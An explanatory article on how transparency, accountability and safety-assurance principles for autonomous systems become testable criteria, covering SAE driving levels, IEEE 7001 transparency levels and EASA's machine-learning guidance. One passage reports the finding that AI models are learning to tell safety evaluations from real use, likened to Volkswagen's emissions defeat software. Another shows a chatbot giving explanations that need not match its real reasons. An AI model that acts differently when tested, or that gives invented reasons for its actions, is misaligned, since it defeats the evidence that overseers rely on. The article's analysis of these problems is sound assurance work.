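# Transparency, accountability and safety assurance requirements for autonomous systems

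## What autonomous systems are and how a requirement becomes a test

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that make decisions a person would otherwise have made. They include driverless taxis, delivery robots, inspection drones and AI agents (software that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction). Such systems can injure people, damage property or do less visible harm, such as unfairly refusing someone a loan. Engineering bodies, regulators and researchers therefore ask that people be able to find out what a system did and why (transparency), that somebody answer for it (accountability), and that its maker give good grounds for calling it safe, both before and after release (safety assurance). Most of the difficulty is in turning these requirements into something an outsider can check on a particular system.

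IEEE 7001, a transparency standard that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published in 2021, has a definition broad enough to cover all these systems. *IEEE P7001* (2021), a paper by members of the drafting group, gives it as "a system that has the capacity to make decisions itself" in response to input data or a stimulus, with more or less human intervention depending on how autonomous the system is. Software such as chatbots and medical diagnosis programs qualifies, as do physical machines such as care robots and drones. The definition doesn't set a limit on how simple a system can be, so a strict reader could include a thermostat, depending on what counts as a decision. In practice, the potential for harm determines which systems are included. The standard's entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* singles out systems that could cause harm,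 including psychological, economic and reputational harm as well as physical injury.

Vehicle engineers tend to avoid the word "autonomous". SAE International advises against it in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) because a car that relies on outside communication is not self-sufficient, and because even the most advanced driving software follows its algorithms and its users' commands. SAE prefers "driving automation". This term is compatible with the IEEE definition, which requires only that the system make decisions and allows any amount of human help.

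### Degrees of autonomy

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels according to how they divide driving tasks between the human and the system. The tasks are steering and controlling speed, watching the road and responding to events, and providing the fallback, which means taking over when a part fails or the system reaches its limits. Fallback often ends in a "minimal risk condition", such as the car being parked at the roadside.

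| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A user who stands ready | Limited |
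| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A level applies to a feature while it is running, so one car may offer Level 1 cruise control and Level 4 parking. The level describes intended roles, so a user who falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is running is still classed as the person who stands ready to take over. According to SAE International, levels are "assigned, rather than measured". The manufacturer declares what it designed the feature to do, and no set of tests can conclusively confirm the declaration. An assessor can still catch a wrong level, for example when a feature declared as Level 4 sometimes needs a remote person to perform the fallback, but even a correct level does not show whether the car is safe.

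The last column of the table shows the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which a maker designed a system to work, such as roads, weather, light, speeds and places. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that drives only inside a military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour. The domain is often a better guide to difficulty than the level. Driverless airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades on fixed courses behind barriers, while a Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather poses a much harder problem. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) uses Waymo's robotaxis to explain the scale. Their limited domain separates them from a Level 5 car, which could go wherever a competent driver can.

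On the road, the edge of the domain can be unclear. A motorway feature that needs visible lane markings may follow the car ahead through a short stretch where they are worn, and ask the user to take over only if the markings stay hidden for longer. The system therefore also decides whether conditions have become bad enough for fallback.

Robots vary in the same way. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop that Marie Farrell and colleagues organised, describes a drone for inspecting underground mines, where satellite positioning does not work. People oversee the mission, but if the signal drops, the drone has to retrace its path and land by itself. The report also describes a triage system for hospital emergency departments, which ranks much lower on any such scale because it suggests diagnoses and leaves the final judgement to a clinician. Researchers have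 drawn up comparable scales for software agents.

### What the operator used to do

Gaps in older safety practice were tolerable because a person operated the machine. Roughly speaking, the state approved the car and licensed the driver separately, and a competent driver handled whatever the engineers had not foreseen.

In an example from SAE International, a brake caliper malfunctions in slow traffic, and the car pulls to the left whenever it brakes. If a Level 2 feature is running, the driver notices the drift and steers back or switches the feature off. At Level 4, the system itself has to recognise the deviation, correct it and keep driving with reduced capability until it reaches a minimal risk condition. Its maker therefore needs requirements that cover faulty calipers and every other fault a driver would have felt through the steering wheel, and has to show that the system meets them.

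General rules for such cases can lead to the wrong action. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Its perception software misclassified the situation, and the car began to pull over instead of standing still. Pulling over is usually cautious, but a driver who knew someone was under the car would presumably not have moved it.

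The operator also knew when to stop and ask. Robot standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover collision forces, emergency stops and the space in which a robot may move. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, they do not address whether a robot recognises the limits of its authority or declines an instruction that it should not follow. The proposal's proponents have a reason to stress this gap, since the proposal is meant to fill it, but these are judgements the operator used to make.

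A human supervisor is still a poor safeguard if they are not paying attention, because the machine may not be competent to operate alone. In January 2026 a UN meeting in Geneva produced rules that let Level 2 systems start some manoeuvres, such as lane changes, without the driver's approval, while the driver stays legally responsible. Vezess' *Érdekes döntést hozott az ENSZ, a magyar autósokat is érintheti* (2026), an article on a Hungarian motoring site, quotes road-safety researchers who warn that drivers pay less attention the more the system does, and that it may be unrealistic to expect them to retake control instantly after long passive supervision.

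### Words for checking

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification suits the use. *IEEE P7001* phrases these as the questions "is this system right?" and "is this the right system?" respectively. A drone could pass every test of a return-to-home function designed for open sky and still be unsuitable for use in a mine.

Where engineers test a requirement can also affect the result. For a robotic arm that captures space debris, one team in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* drew up 20 requirements and tested in simulation and on hardware. The real arm's limits constrained some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

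Assurance is the wider work of giving people justified confidence that a system has a property such as safety. Test results contribute to it, often as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the maker has taken every safety measure. A machine that moves among people will have some, so someone has to decide whether to accept it. The workshop report calls the assurance of autonomous systems unresolved because much current practice comes from conventional machines and works poorly for unpredictable surroundings and for components whose inner workings engineers cannot inspect.

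### From principle to judgement

A principle names a value, such as transparency. Before anyone can say whether a system meets it, the principle must become a requirement, which states what the value demands of that kind of system. The requirement must then become a testable criterion, which is a statement about the system that evidence can show to be true or false. The evidence may consist of logs, test results, documents or interviews. An assessor then judges whether it is enough to decide if the system meets the criterion.

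Published standards enter this chain at different points. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023) lists five types: specifications, test methods, practices, guidelines and definitions. A specification sets explicit requirements, while a test method describes a procedure that produces a result. The SAE levels are essentially definitions, so a car cannot fail them. If a specification comes without a test method, the assessor has to devise the test.

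*IEEE P7001* cites a survey that found transparency in 73 of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, and adds that such documents each define it in their own vague way. A requirement that a delivery robot be understandable to bystanders, for example, could concern what the machine is, where it is about to go, who runs it or what it records. Turn signals alone would not have been enough in the trial of two trash-barrel robots in New York City that *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025) describes. Passers-by wanted to know whether they had met a commercial product, an art project or public infrastructure, because the answer would have changed how they dealt with the robot.

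Many requirements are too vague to test. Cities Today reported on proposed principles under which pavement robots should "respect the shy distance normally observed by humans walking or standing" and must not alarm people or animals. It is hard to see how a robot could fail either requirement, because the wording gives no distance in metres, no way to measure alarm, and no limit on how many people a robot may alarm.

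The two principles can also diverge. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a robot that frightens a tired walker by following them home at night, quietly and at a constant safe distance. It also cites an experiment in which people found robots more trustworthy when they approached quickly and humans more trustworthy when they approached slowly, so human habits may be the wrong standard for robots.

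IEEE 7001 comes closer to a test because it grades transparency in checkable levels. At the lowest level for the general public, people should be unlikely to mistake the system for anything but an autonomous system, and it should identify itself at the start of an interaction. *IEEE P7001* applies this to a fictional hospital cleaning robot, which should be evidently a machine and use lights and sounds to indicate what it is doing. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* documents a real experiment that applied the same standard through gestures and signs in the room. In each case, the assessor asks whether the property is "demonstrably present".

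Checking that a robot has a signal lamp is easy, but the lamp may mean nothing to the people who see it. A stricter criterion has to test whether bystanders understand the signal. It might require, to use invented numbers, that at least 90 of 100 pedestrians who have never encountered the robot, half of them tested after dark, can tell within three seconds of its signal which way it will turn. Many robots would probably fail this test as long as each maker invents its own signals. ISO received a proposal for a specification on robot-to-human signals only in May 2024.

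A survey can establish that people understand a picture of the signal, but evidence that they notice it while walking would have to come from the street. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) reviews research on pavement robots that used online surveys, YouTube videos, experiments, field observation and on-the-spot interviews. Field studies also reveal behaviour that few people would script for a laboratory. *Walking with Robots* (2026) mentions children who played with a robot's sensors and passers-by in Tallinn who helped delivery robots stuck in snow.

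The test still requires the assessor's judgement. A lamp doesn't help blind pedestrians, and a trial that leaves them out of its sample won't reveal this. A trial on dry summer afternoons can't support conclusions about a robot whose operational design domain includes winter evenings. Someone also has to decide whether 90 out of 100 is enough, given what the other ten might do.

### Product, process and outcome

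A criterion can concern the product, how its maker works or what happens in use. The turn signal is a product criterion, as are limits on collision force. An inspector can check product criteria directly, but only the ones the standard includes. *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* argues that ISO 13482, the 2014 standard for personal care robots, lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders. A delivery robot built to that standard could therefore pass without anyone having checked whether it is safe for the people around it.

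Process criteria concern how an organisation works. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2026) has issued voluntary guidance on how companies should train, assess and retrain remote assistants, the people who advise a driverless vehicle when it gets stuck. In one of SAE International's examples, an assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object in the lane is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed, but the car still does all the driving. An auditor can inspect the assistant's training records. Good records make good decisions more likely, but they do not establish that the assistant will recognise the bag. Most specifications mix the two kinds of criteria. The fictional cleaning robot in *IEEE P7001*, for example, needs lights and a data recorder, and its maker needs certified quality management and complete audit trails.

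Outcome criteria are based on a system's results in use. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans* (Walford, 2026) reports a study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. Figures like these come closest to what the public wants to know, and they include failures for which nobody had written a criterion. But they are the last to become available, because a company has to release the cars before anyone can count crashes, and they apply only to the places and conditions in which the cars drove. They also depend on how crashes are reported, and the same study found that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement. For the delivery robot, a comparable measure might be how many people per hundred trips step into the road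 to avoid it, which a city would have to arrange for someone to count.

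## What expert bodies ask for

Most of the demands on autonomous systems go back to a few documents that public bodies and engineers wrote between 2010 and 2021. In 2010 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds university research in Britain, gathered experts to draw up five Principles of Robotics. *IEEE P7001* describes them as the first national-level policy on AI. IEEE's ethics initiative published the first full edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* in 2019. That year an expert group set up by the European Commission also issued its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, and the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy countries, adopted a set of AI principles. UNESCO's member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in 2021.

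All five texts cover transparency, accountability and safety, but they ask for rather different things.

| Body | Transparency | Accountability | Safety assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPSRC | Users can tell that a robot is a machine | People can find out who is legally responsible for a robot | Makers use design processes that assure safety and security |
| IEEE, *Ethically Aligned Design* | People can discover the basis of a particular decision | The system provides a clear rationale for its decisions | Makers and operators give evidence that the system is effective and fit for its purpose |
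| EU expert group | Traceability, explainability and communication | Audits, reports of harm, and redress | Resistance to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy and reliability |
| OECD | People can understand and challenge outcomes | Developers and operators answer for the system according to their roles | The system works properly in normal use and foreseeable misuse |
| UNESCO | People know when AI informs a decision and can ask for reasons | Responsibility always falls on a person or an existing legal entity | Makers and users prevent and deal with unwanted harm throughout the system's life |

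The EPSRC's accountability principle is the closest to a testable criterion. Its drafters suggested a register like the one for cars, and an inspector could check whether a robot is on it and who is listed as responsible. IEEE's principle calls for a clear rationale for decisions, which overlaps with transparency and doesn't settle who has to answer for a bad decision.

None of the bodies gives a figure for acceptable risk in its safety requirements. The EPSRC asks about the design process, while the OECD asks about behaviour in use. A delivery robot could therefore satisfy the EPSRC through its maker's design records and still fail the OECD's principle by behaving unsafely on the pavement.

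### Agreement on a word

*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, found transparency in 73 of 84 sets of guidelines. No complete list of such documents existed, so Jobin and colleagues searched the web, followed links and citations, and kept the texts that set out ethical principles for AI. They coded the texts by hand and sorted related terms into eleven groups. The transparency group also included explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure, so a document that used any of these terms counted towards the 73. No group appeared in all 84 documents, and most of the documents came from richer countries.

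The count is good evidence that guideline writers care about some kind of openness, but much weaker evidence that they would call the same system transparent. Suppose a bank's chatbot identifies itself as software, rejects a loan application and stores a complete log. It meets the EPSRC's principle because nobody has mistaken it for a person. The log provides traceability, one of the EU group's three elements. But the chatbot fails the OECD's definition because it gives the applicant no reason for the rejection that they could contest.

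*IEEE P7001* concludes that no definition of transparency would satisfy everyone, and defines it for the standard as a transfer of information from the system or its designers to a particular person or group. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of the system's actions, and in a form meaningful to the recipient. A chatbot that gave an applicant a polite but invented reason would fail this test, though the OECD's wording does not clearly rule out such a reason.

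### Newer evidence on autonomy

The five texts mostly predate AI agents. The main international review of the evidence on agents is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), more than 100 experts contributed to this second edition and had full discretion over its content, while 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated its advisory panel. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, so it is included here as evidence about whether the demands in the five texts can still be met.

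According to the summary in CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* (2026), human oversight becomes harder as AI systems become more autonomous, and current safeguards reduce failures but remain insufficient for many high-stakes uses. Fattahi's briefing on the same findings, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), adds that models are learning to distinguish safety evaluations from real use.

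This last finding undermines any demand for evidence of safety before release, because such evidence relies on a system behaving in use as it did in the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did not, because their software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. In that case, engineers had deliberately written this behaviour into the code, where investigators could find it. Singapore's government and NIST, the US standards institute, have begun separate work on agents.

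### How demands rise with autonomy

The EU expert group said in 2019 that, as a general rule, the less a person can oversee a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has worked this rule out in detail. Its March 2024 guidance on machine learning (software that learns from data) sorts systems by how much authority the person hands over. EASA expects every applicant for approval to assess safety, security and ethics, whatever the level. The table shows what each level adds for the person working with the system.

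| Level | Division of work | Example | What EASA adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: human augmentation | The system improves what a person perceives | A better display of nearby aircraft | Nothing beyond existing rules for cockpit design |
| 1B: human assistance | The system helps a person choose | Advice on where to divert a flight | Explanations that help the person judge the advice |
| 2A: cooperation | The system acts within a fixed division of tasks, and the person can override it | Setting up the aircraft for an approach | Feedback on what the system decided or did, in time for a veto |
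| 2B: collaboration | Person and system pursue a shared goal and can redivide tasks as they go | A virtual co-pilot beside a single pilot | A shared picture of the situation, reasoned alternatives, and alerts when the person decides badly under time pressure |
| 3A: advanced automation with a human safeguard | The system decides and acts, and a person steps in only when needed | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough information for that person to override the system |
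| 3B: advanced automation without supervision | The system decides and acts alone | A fully autonomous flight | No explanation during operation, because there is no end user |

The 2024 guidance sets objectives only for Levels 1 and 2, so its entries for Level 3 are forecasts. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released the newest version, Proposed Issue 03, for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to Level 3, reinforcement learning (where software learns by trial and error from rewards) and symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit facts and rules). EASA's scale now also has a Level 0, for systems that process information in the background with no link to a decision.

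The proposal describes two kinds of oversight for Level 3, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the proposal's opening chapters. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system alerts them, while under delegated oversight an independent machine takes over monitoring the system. That machine would presumably need its own assurance, including evidence that it doesn't fail in the same conditions as the system it monitors.

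Not all demands increase with each level. The need for explanations in the cockpit or control room grows up to Level 3A and disappears at 3B. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators still need to know how the system works at 3B, and investigators probably need better records because there is no pilot to interview. EASA already asks applicants at the lower levels to record the data needed to explain a system's behaviour after the event.

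Some of these objectives are close to being testable. EASA counts an explanation as relevant if the person receiving it can use it to assess whether a decision was appropriate. An assessor could put pilots in a simulator, give them a mixture of good and bad diversion advice, and see whether the explanations help them tell the two apart. EASA also expects a system that can lower the landing gear to inform the crew before doing so, since the change affects how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, a full explanation may have to wait until afterwards.

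EASA rates systems on two scales, autonomy and criticality, which is roughly how much harm a failure could do. A Level 1A display can rank high on criticality if pilots rely on it to avoid a collision. In 2024 EASA said it would at first keep machine learning out of the most critical functions, whatever the level of autonomy. According to mefby, Proposed Issue 03 would let an applicant who demonstrates a net gain in safety meet a standard one step lower, though never for the most catastrophic failures. The nuclear sector is developing a similar scheme. ONR's *Characterisation of AI* (2026), a report on the website of Britain's nuclear regulator, proposes autonomy levels and lists factors that affect human oversight.

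Accountability changes abruptly at Level 3. Up to Level 2, the person keeps full oversight and remains accountable, so EASA considers existing practice sufficient. At Level 3, the system has full authority, and the 2024 guidance postponed dealing with the consequences. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed questions authorities might ask applicants, which still included "who remains responsible" under advanced automation.

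### Where the bodies disagree

Expert bodies disagree on whether requirements should prescribe technology. IEEE 7001 applies the same definitions to hand-written control software and to machine learning. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, describes the requirements in EASA's first proposed AI rules as technology-independent too. EASA's 2024 guidance, however, allowed software trained on labelled examples in moderately critical functions but restricted software that finds patterns in unlabelled data to the least critical ones, because methods for checking it were less mature. According to Proposed Issue 03, as quoted by mefby, artificial general intelligence "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified".

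Even neutrally worded requirements can favour one technology. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* notes that symbolic systems are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned systems usually scale better. A strict demand for explanations therefore gives makers a reason to choose symbolic methods, even if it doesn't name them. EASA has seen aviation's safety standards push some applicants back towards knowledge-based AI. A ban on neural networks would be easier to enforce, but it would probably exclude camera-based landing guidance, one of the applications on which EASA tried out its own guidance. Limits tied to criticality seem better while there is little experience, and EASA has said it will revisit them.

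The bodies also differ on whether a system's decisions must be explainable or only traceable. *Ethically Aligned Design* says that people should always be able to discover the basis of a decision. The EU expert group accepted that it is not always possible to explain why a "black box" model produced a particular output. It said that traceability, audits and clear communication about what the system can do may then have to take the place of an explanation. EASA also allows models that engineers can't fully explain, provided that the remaining risk is limited, for example by a monitor that switches to a conventional backup. It does not let applicants use such a backup to make up for gaps in the safety, security or ethics assessments.

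The kind of transparency a system needs depends on who needs the information and when. An investigator can work from a log months later, but a pilot who has to accept or reject a diversion needs the reason while there is still time to act on it, and a refused loan applicant needs it before the deadline for an appeal. Traceability alone is therefore too weak a requirement for the pilot and the applicant. Explanations can also mislead. *IEEE P7001* points out that providing one doesn't necessarily make a system's actions completely transparent.

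UNESCO goes furthest in rejecting some forms of autonomy altogether. Its recommendation states that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. The EPSRC's first principle is narrower and opposes robots designed solely or primarily to kill or harm people, except for national security. EASA leaves open the possibility of full autonomy. It has a level for flights without human supervision and is working out what the makers of such systems would have to show.

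Read literally, UNESCO's rule would forbid driverless cars, which make decisions every minute that could kill someone. Its drafters presumably had deliberate choices in mind, such as whom to treat or whom to shoot, but regulators would have to decide which choices the rule covers. Digital Watch's *EASA survey reveals cautious optimism over aviation AI ethics* reports that aviation professionals gave eight hypothetical uses of AI an average acceptance score of 4.4 out of 7, and that two-thirds of them rejected at least one. This doesn't settle the matter either, because someone who rejects one use could still accept a good deal of autonomy in others.

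### Principles without tests

A common objection to all these documents is that they bind nobody. A company can endorse all of them without changing anything, and no assessor could prove a breach, because the texts contain few testable criteria. Porter, Habli and colleagues support such principles but concede, in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022), that much of what governments publish is abstract and that how to implement it remains unclear. In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the research programme RAI UK reviewed earlier projects and likewise found growing agreement on the principles and a need to put them into practice.

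Defenders reply that principles set the agenda for standards and law. Porter and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, as an example of principles starting to become regulation. In aviation, EASA built the entry stage of its framework on the EU expert group's guidelines and adapted the group's checklist into questions for companies. It has applied its first two guidance papers in certification projects, through special conditions for particular designs. In November 2025 it proposed general rules for Levels 1 and 2 in response to the AI Act.

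Some requirements from expert bodies remain vague. EASA's 2024 guidance asks applicants to ensure that a system "bears no risk" of creating over-reliance or emotional attachment. No applicant could show that a risk is zero, and pilots can come to over-rely on almost any device that usually works. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, shows the agency moving over-reliance into its human-factors objectives, where an assessor could at least measure how often pilots accept bad advice. Other objectives state what applicants must provide but leave the content to them. One, for example, requires companies to define target values and thresholds for monitoring a system in service but gives no numbers.

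The rules are also unfinished. Comments on the November 2025 proposal closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal, also unpublished at that point, will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

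## Transparency as graded, checkable levels

IEEE 7001 was, as far as its drafters knew, the first standard devoted to transparency. The project began in December 2016, in response to a recommendation in an early draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*. IEEE approved the standard in December 2021 and published it in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). *IEEE P7001*, a paper from July 2021, describes a draft, so the published standard takes precedence where the two differ.

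The standard rates a system from 0 (no transparency) to 5 for each of five groups of people, with a yes-or-no check at each level above 0. The drafters chose five levels to have enough steps to compare systems and a noticeable difference between one step and the next. Level 1 covers what a well-designed system of 2021 already had or could easily add. The higher levels deliberately go beyond normal practice, and some require techniques that researchers were still developing.

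Transparency is the transfer of honest, relevant and meaningful information. The information may come from the designers as well as from the machine, so manuals and test records count. Explainability is the part of transparency that reaches laypeople, meaning how far the system's internal state and decision-making are "accessible to non-expert stakeholders". A raw data log can therefore make a robot transparent to an investigator without making it explainable to its owner. The scope statement IEEE published with the standard also covers training data and how a system's parts interact, but excludes the transparency of one system to another.

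### Five groups of people

| Group | Why they need transparency | What the levels require, with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Users | To predict what the system will do and judge how far to trust it | Instructions, then answers to questions |
| Public and bystanders | To share spaces with such systems and take part in debates about them | A system that people recognise as a machine, then information about the data it collects |
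| Safety certifiers | To check the maker's evidence of safety | A specification and test records, then a simulation, source code or details of training data |
| Accident investigators | To find out what happened and why | A recording device, then logs of decisions and the reasons for them |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | To advise courts and insurers | Certified quality management, then an ethical risk assessment and audit trails |

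The five ratings are independent. A system can rate well for lawyers because its maker keeps good records, yet rate poorly for bystanders because they cannot tell what it is filming.

People don't always fit one group. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) leaves the groups out of its scoresheet for this reason, citing interviews in which people took on the viewpoints of several roles at different times. IEEE 7001 also has no scale for what companies that build on someone else's AI model need from their suppliers, because it treats builders as the people who apply the standard. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), a study of what different people need from generative AI, presents builders of a high-stakes chatbot with models that offer different kinds of transparency. One model helps the team explain answers to users, another comes with reports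 comparing its accuracy and safety with those of its rivals, and another has a process for raising serious errors with the provider.

### The levels for users and investigators

In the table below, the users column follows Winikoff and colleagues' summary of the published standard. The investigators column follows the shortened version for robots in *IEEE P7001*.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
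|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | General information on how the system works, including its data where relevant | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident, for playback |
| 2 | The same information in interactive form, such as a simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and the robot's movements |
| 3 | Answers to "why did you do that?" | A log that follows an existing open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
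| 4 | Answers to "what would you do if...?" | A log that also gives the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation | Tools from the maker for visualising the log |

The draft had left Level 5 for users undefined. For a care robot, a booklet could satisfy Level 1. At Level 3, the robot's owner could ask why it had just woken her, and at Level 4 she could ask what it would do if she fell. A Level 5 robot would presumably explain its actions without being asked, and explain less once she was familiar with its behavior.

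The levels for most groups, including investigators, are cumulative, so a robot at Level 4 also has everything that Levels 1 to 3 require. The levels for users are not cumulative, so a maker may offer an interactive guide instead of a manual, or offer both. A rating for users therefore has to list every level the system meets, since "3" alone could describe a robot that answers questions but comes with no instructions.

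The levels for investigators differ a lot in how hard they are to reach. Few robots had a Level 2 log in 2021, though engineers could have built one without much trouble. Level 3 was harder because there was no standard log format. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) has since proposed one, in which the field for decisions and reasons is optional. Level 4 requires access to the inner workings of the control software, which a robot's programming interface doesn't normally provide. A hand-written planner could log the rule it applied, but it is less clear what would count as the reason for a neural network's decision, and the level's definition doesn't specify it.

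### Two imaginary robots

The standard defines a System Transparency Assessment for existing systems and a System Transparency Specification for systems still in design. The assessment records which levels a system meets for each of the five groups, with the evidence for each level. The specification sets the levels that a planned system will have to meet. *IEEE P7001* demonstrates the assessment on RoboTED, a fictional intelligent teddy bear, and the specification on a fictional hospital vacuum cleaner from a company called nextVac.

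| Group | RoboTED: levels met | Hospital cleaner: levels required |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2: a manual for parents and an online visual guide for parents and children | 1 and 2: a manual on use and maintenance, and an online visual guide for staff |
| Public | 1: the bear announces that it is a robot when it is switched on or wakes | 1 and 2: lights and sounds indicate what it is doing, visible cues show where the sensors are, and public information explains what data it stores |
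| Certifiers | 2: a toy-safety certificate, and descriptions of the system and its validation | 3: safety certificates, the same descriptions and a simulation |
| Investigators | 2: a time-stamped data log | 3: a log that includes high-level decisions |
| Lawyers | 2: an ethical risk assessment | 4: certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance and complete audit trails |

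RoboTED first appeared in *RoboTed*, a case study in ethical risk assessment (Winfield and Winkle, 2020). It recognises faces through cameras in its eyes, talks through an online chatbot, and shuffles and crawls on motorised limbs. The risk assessment found that a child might become addicted to the bear or come to believe that it cared for them, and that hackers might access its images and voice clips. It also found that the bear kept no log, which would have made accidents almost impossible to investigate. The transparency assessment assumes that the maker has since added one. Without the log, the rating for investigators would fall from 2 to 0.

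An assessor can check each of these ratings by reading the manual, switching on the bear and asking to see the log. The rating for the public is open to doubt because a system must identify itself at the start of any interaction, and RoboTED does so only when it powers up or wakes. A friend who picks up the bear when it is already awake hears no announcement, so a strict assessor could refuse Level 1. Even a child who hears the announcement may not understand that a robot can't love them, which was one of the dangers in the risk assessment.

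To develop the hospital cleaner, nextVac first visits hospitals and care homes to talk to staff, facilities managers and cleaning contractors. It then writes the transparency specification, followed by a first product design. Next it assesses the design's ethical risks using BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, and repeats the process until the design is feasible, suits its customers and deals with the risks.

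The company also has to justify not providing higher levels of transparency. It leaves out Levels 3 and 4 for users because the robot has only a few behaviours, which lights and sounds can indicate. It leaves out Levels 4 and 5 for investigators for the same reason, and because the robot doesn't learn. These written justifications may be the most useful part of the specification, since a hospital can dispute them before anyone builds the robot. For example, a nurse who finds the cleaning robot parked across a fire door might want to ask it why, and a light that means "stopped" doesn't give the reason.

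### What compliance means

A system complies with IEEE 7001 if it reaches Level 1 for a single group. *IEEE P7001* says practically all robots already come with the manual that Level 1 for users requires, so almost any robot on the market could claim compliance. The paper calls a bare statement of compliance misleading and says makers should give the ratings for each group instead. A buyer should ask for those ratings and the evidence behind them.

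Averaging the ratings isn't useful, because a 4 for audit trails doesn't make up for a 0 for data logging. The standard also doesn't set the level that a given use requires. A household vacuum cleaner may need little transparency and a driverless car a great deal, but the required level depends on an ethical risk assessment, which the maker often carries out. A hospital or regulator could use the standard's levels to set its own minimum. For example, a hospital could refuse to buy any robot rated below Level 3 for investigators.

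The drafters knew that some of the higher levels required techniques that weren't ready, such as those for answering laypeople's "why" and "what if" questions and for thoroughly verifying systems that learn. They argued that assessing such systems was still worthwhile because a low rating exposes a gap. A buyer is indeed better off knowing that a robot can't explain itself, but a level that no product can reach doesn't help anyone choose between products.

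In 2021, a robot that could answer "why did you do that?", as Level 3 requires, was beyond the state of the art. A maker can now connect almost any robot to a language model that will answer the question fluently, whether or not the model has access to the real reason for the action.

### Whether the explanation is true

Winikoff and colleagues tested this by asking ChatGPT to plan a visit to Wellington and then to explain its suggestions. It handled more kinds of question than they expected. But when they asked why it hadn't recommended one gelato shop, it listed reasons for going there and gave none for leaving it out. They also had no information on whether anyone had taken steps to make its explanations match the real reasons for its suggestions, so they rated the explanations' reliability as low.

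An assessor who reads the standard literally could still give such a system Level 3 for users, because it has a function that answers "why" questions. The standard's definition of transparency requires honest information, which ought to prevent this, but the user levels don't test for honesty. Winikoff and colleagues point to the standard's own example of a medical diagnosis system, which clinicians must be able to ask "why" and "what if". The assessment doesn't cover how clinicians would know whether an answer gives the actual reason.

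Their scoresheet adds this check. One way for an assessor to carry it out is to ask the developers how the system produces its explanations. If they come straight from the part that makes the decisions, or from a log of what it did, the assessor has good reason to believe them. A service robot in their sample keeps such a log, although its developers have to extract the answers by hand. If a separate model generates the explanations, the developers need to show that it stays consistent with the part that makes the decisions.

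The assessor can also check an explanation by experiment, looking for two cases that the system treats differently and seeing whether the explanation mentions only features they share. Suppose a bank's software accepts one applicant and rejects another who has the same salary but a different postcode. If it explains the rejection by salary alone, the explanation is at best incomplete.

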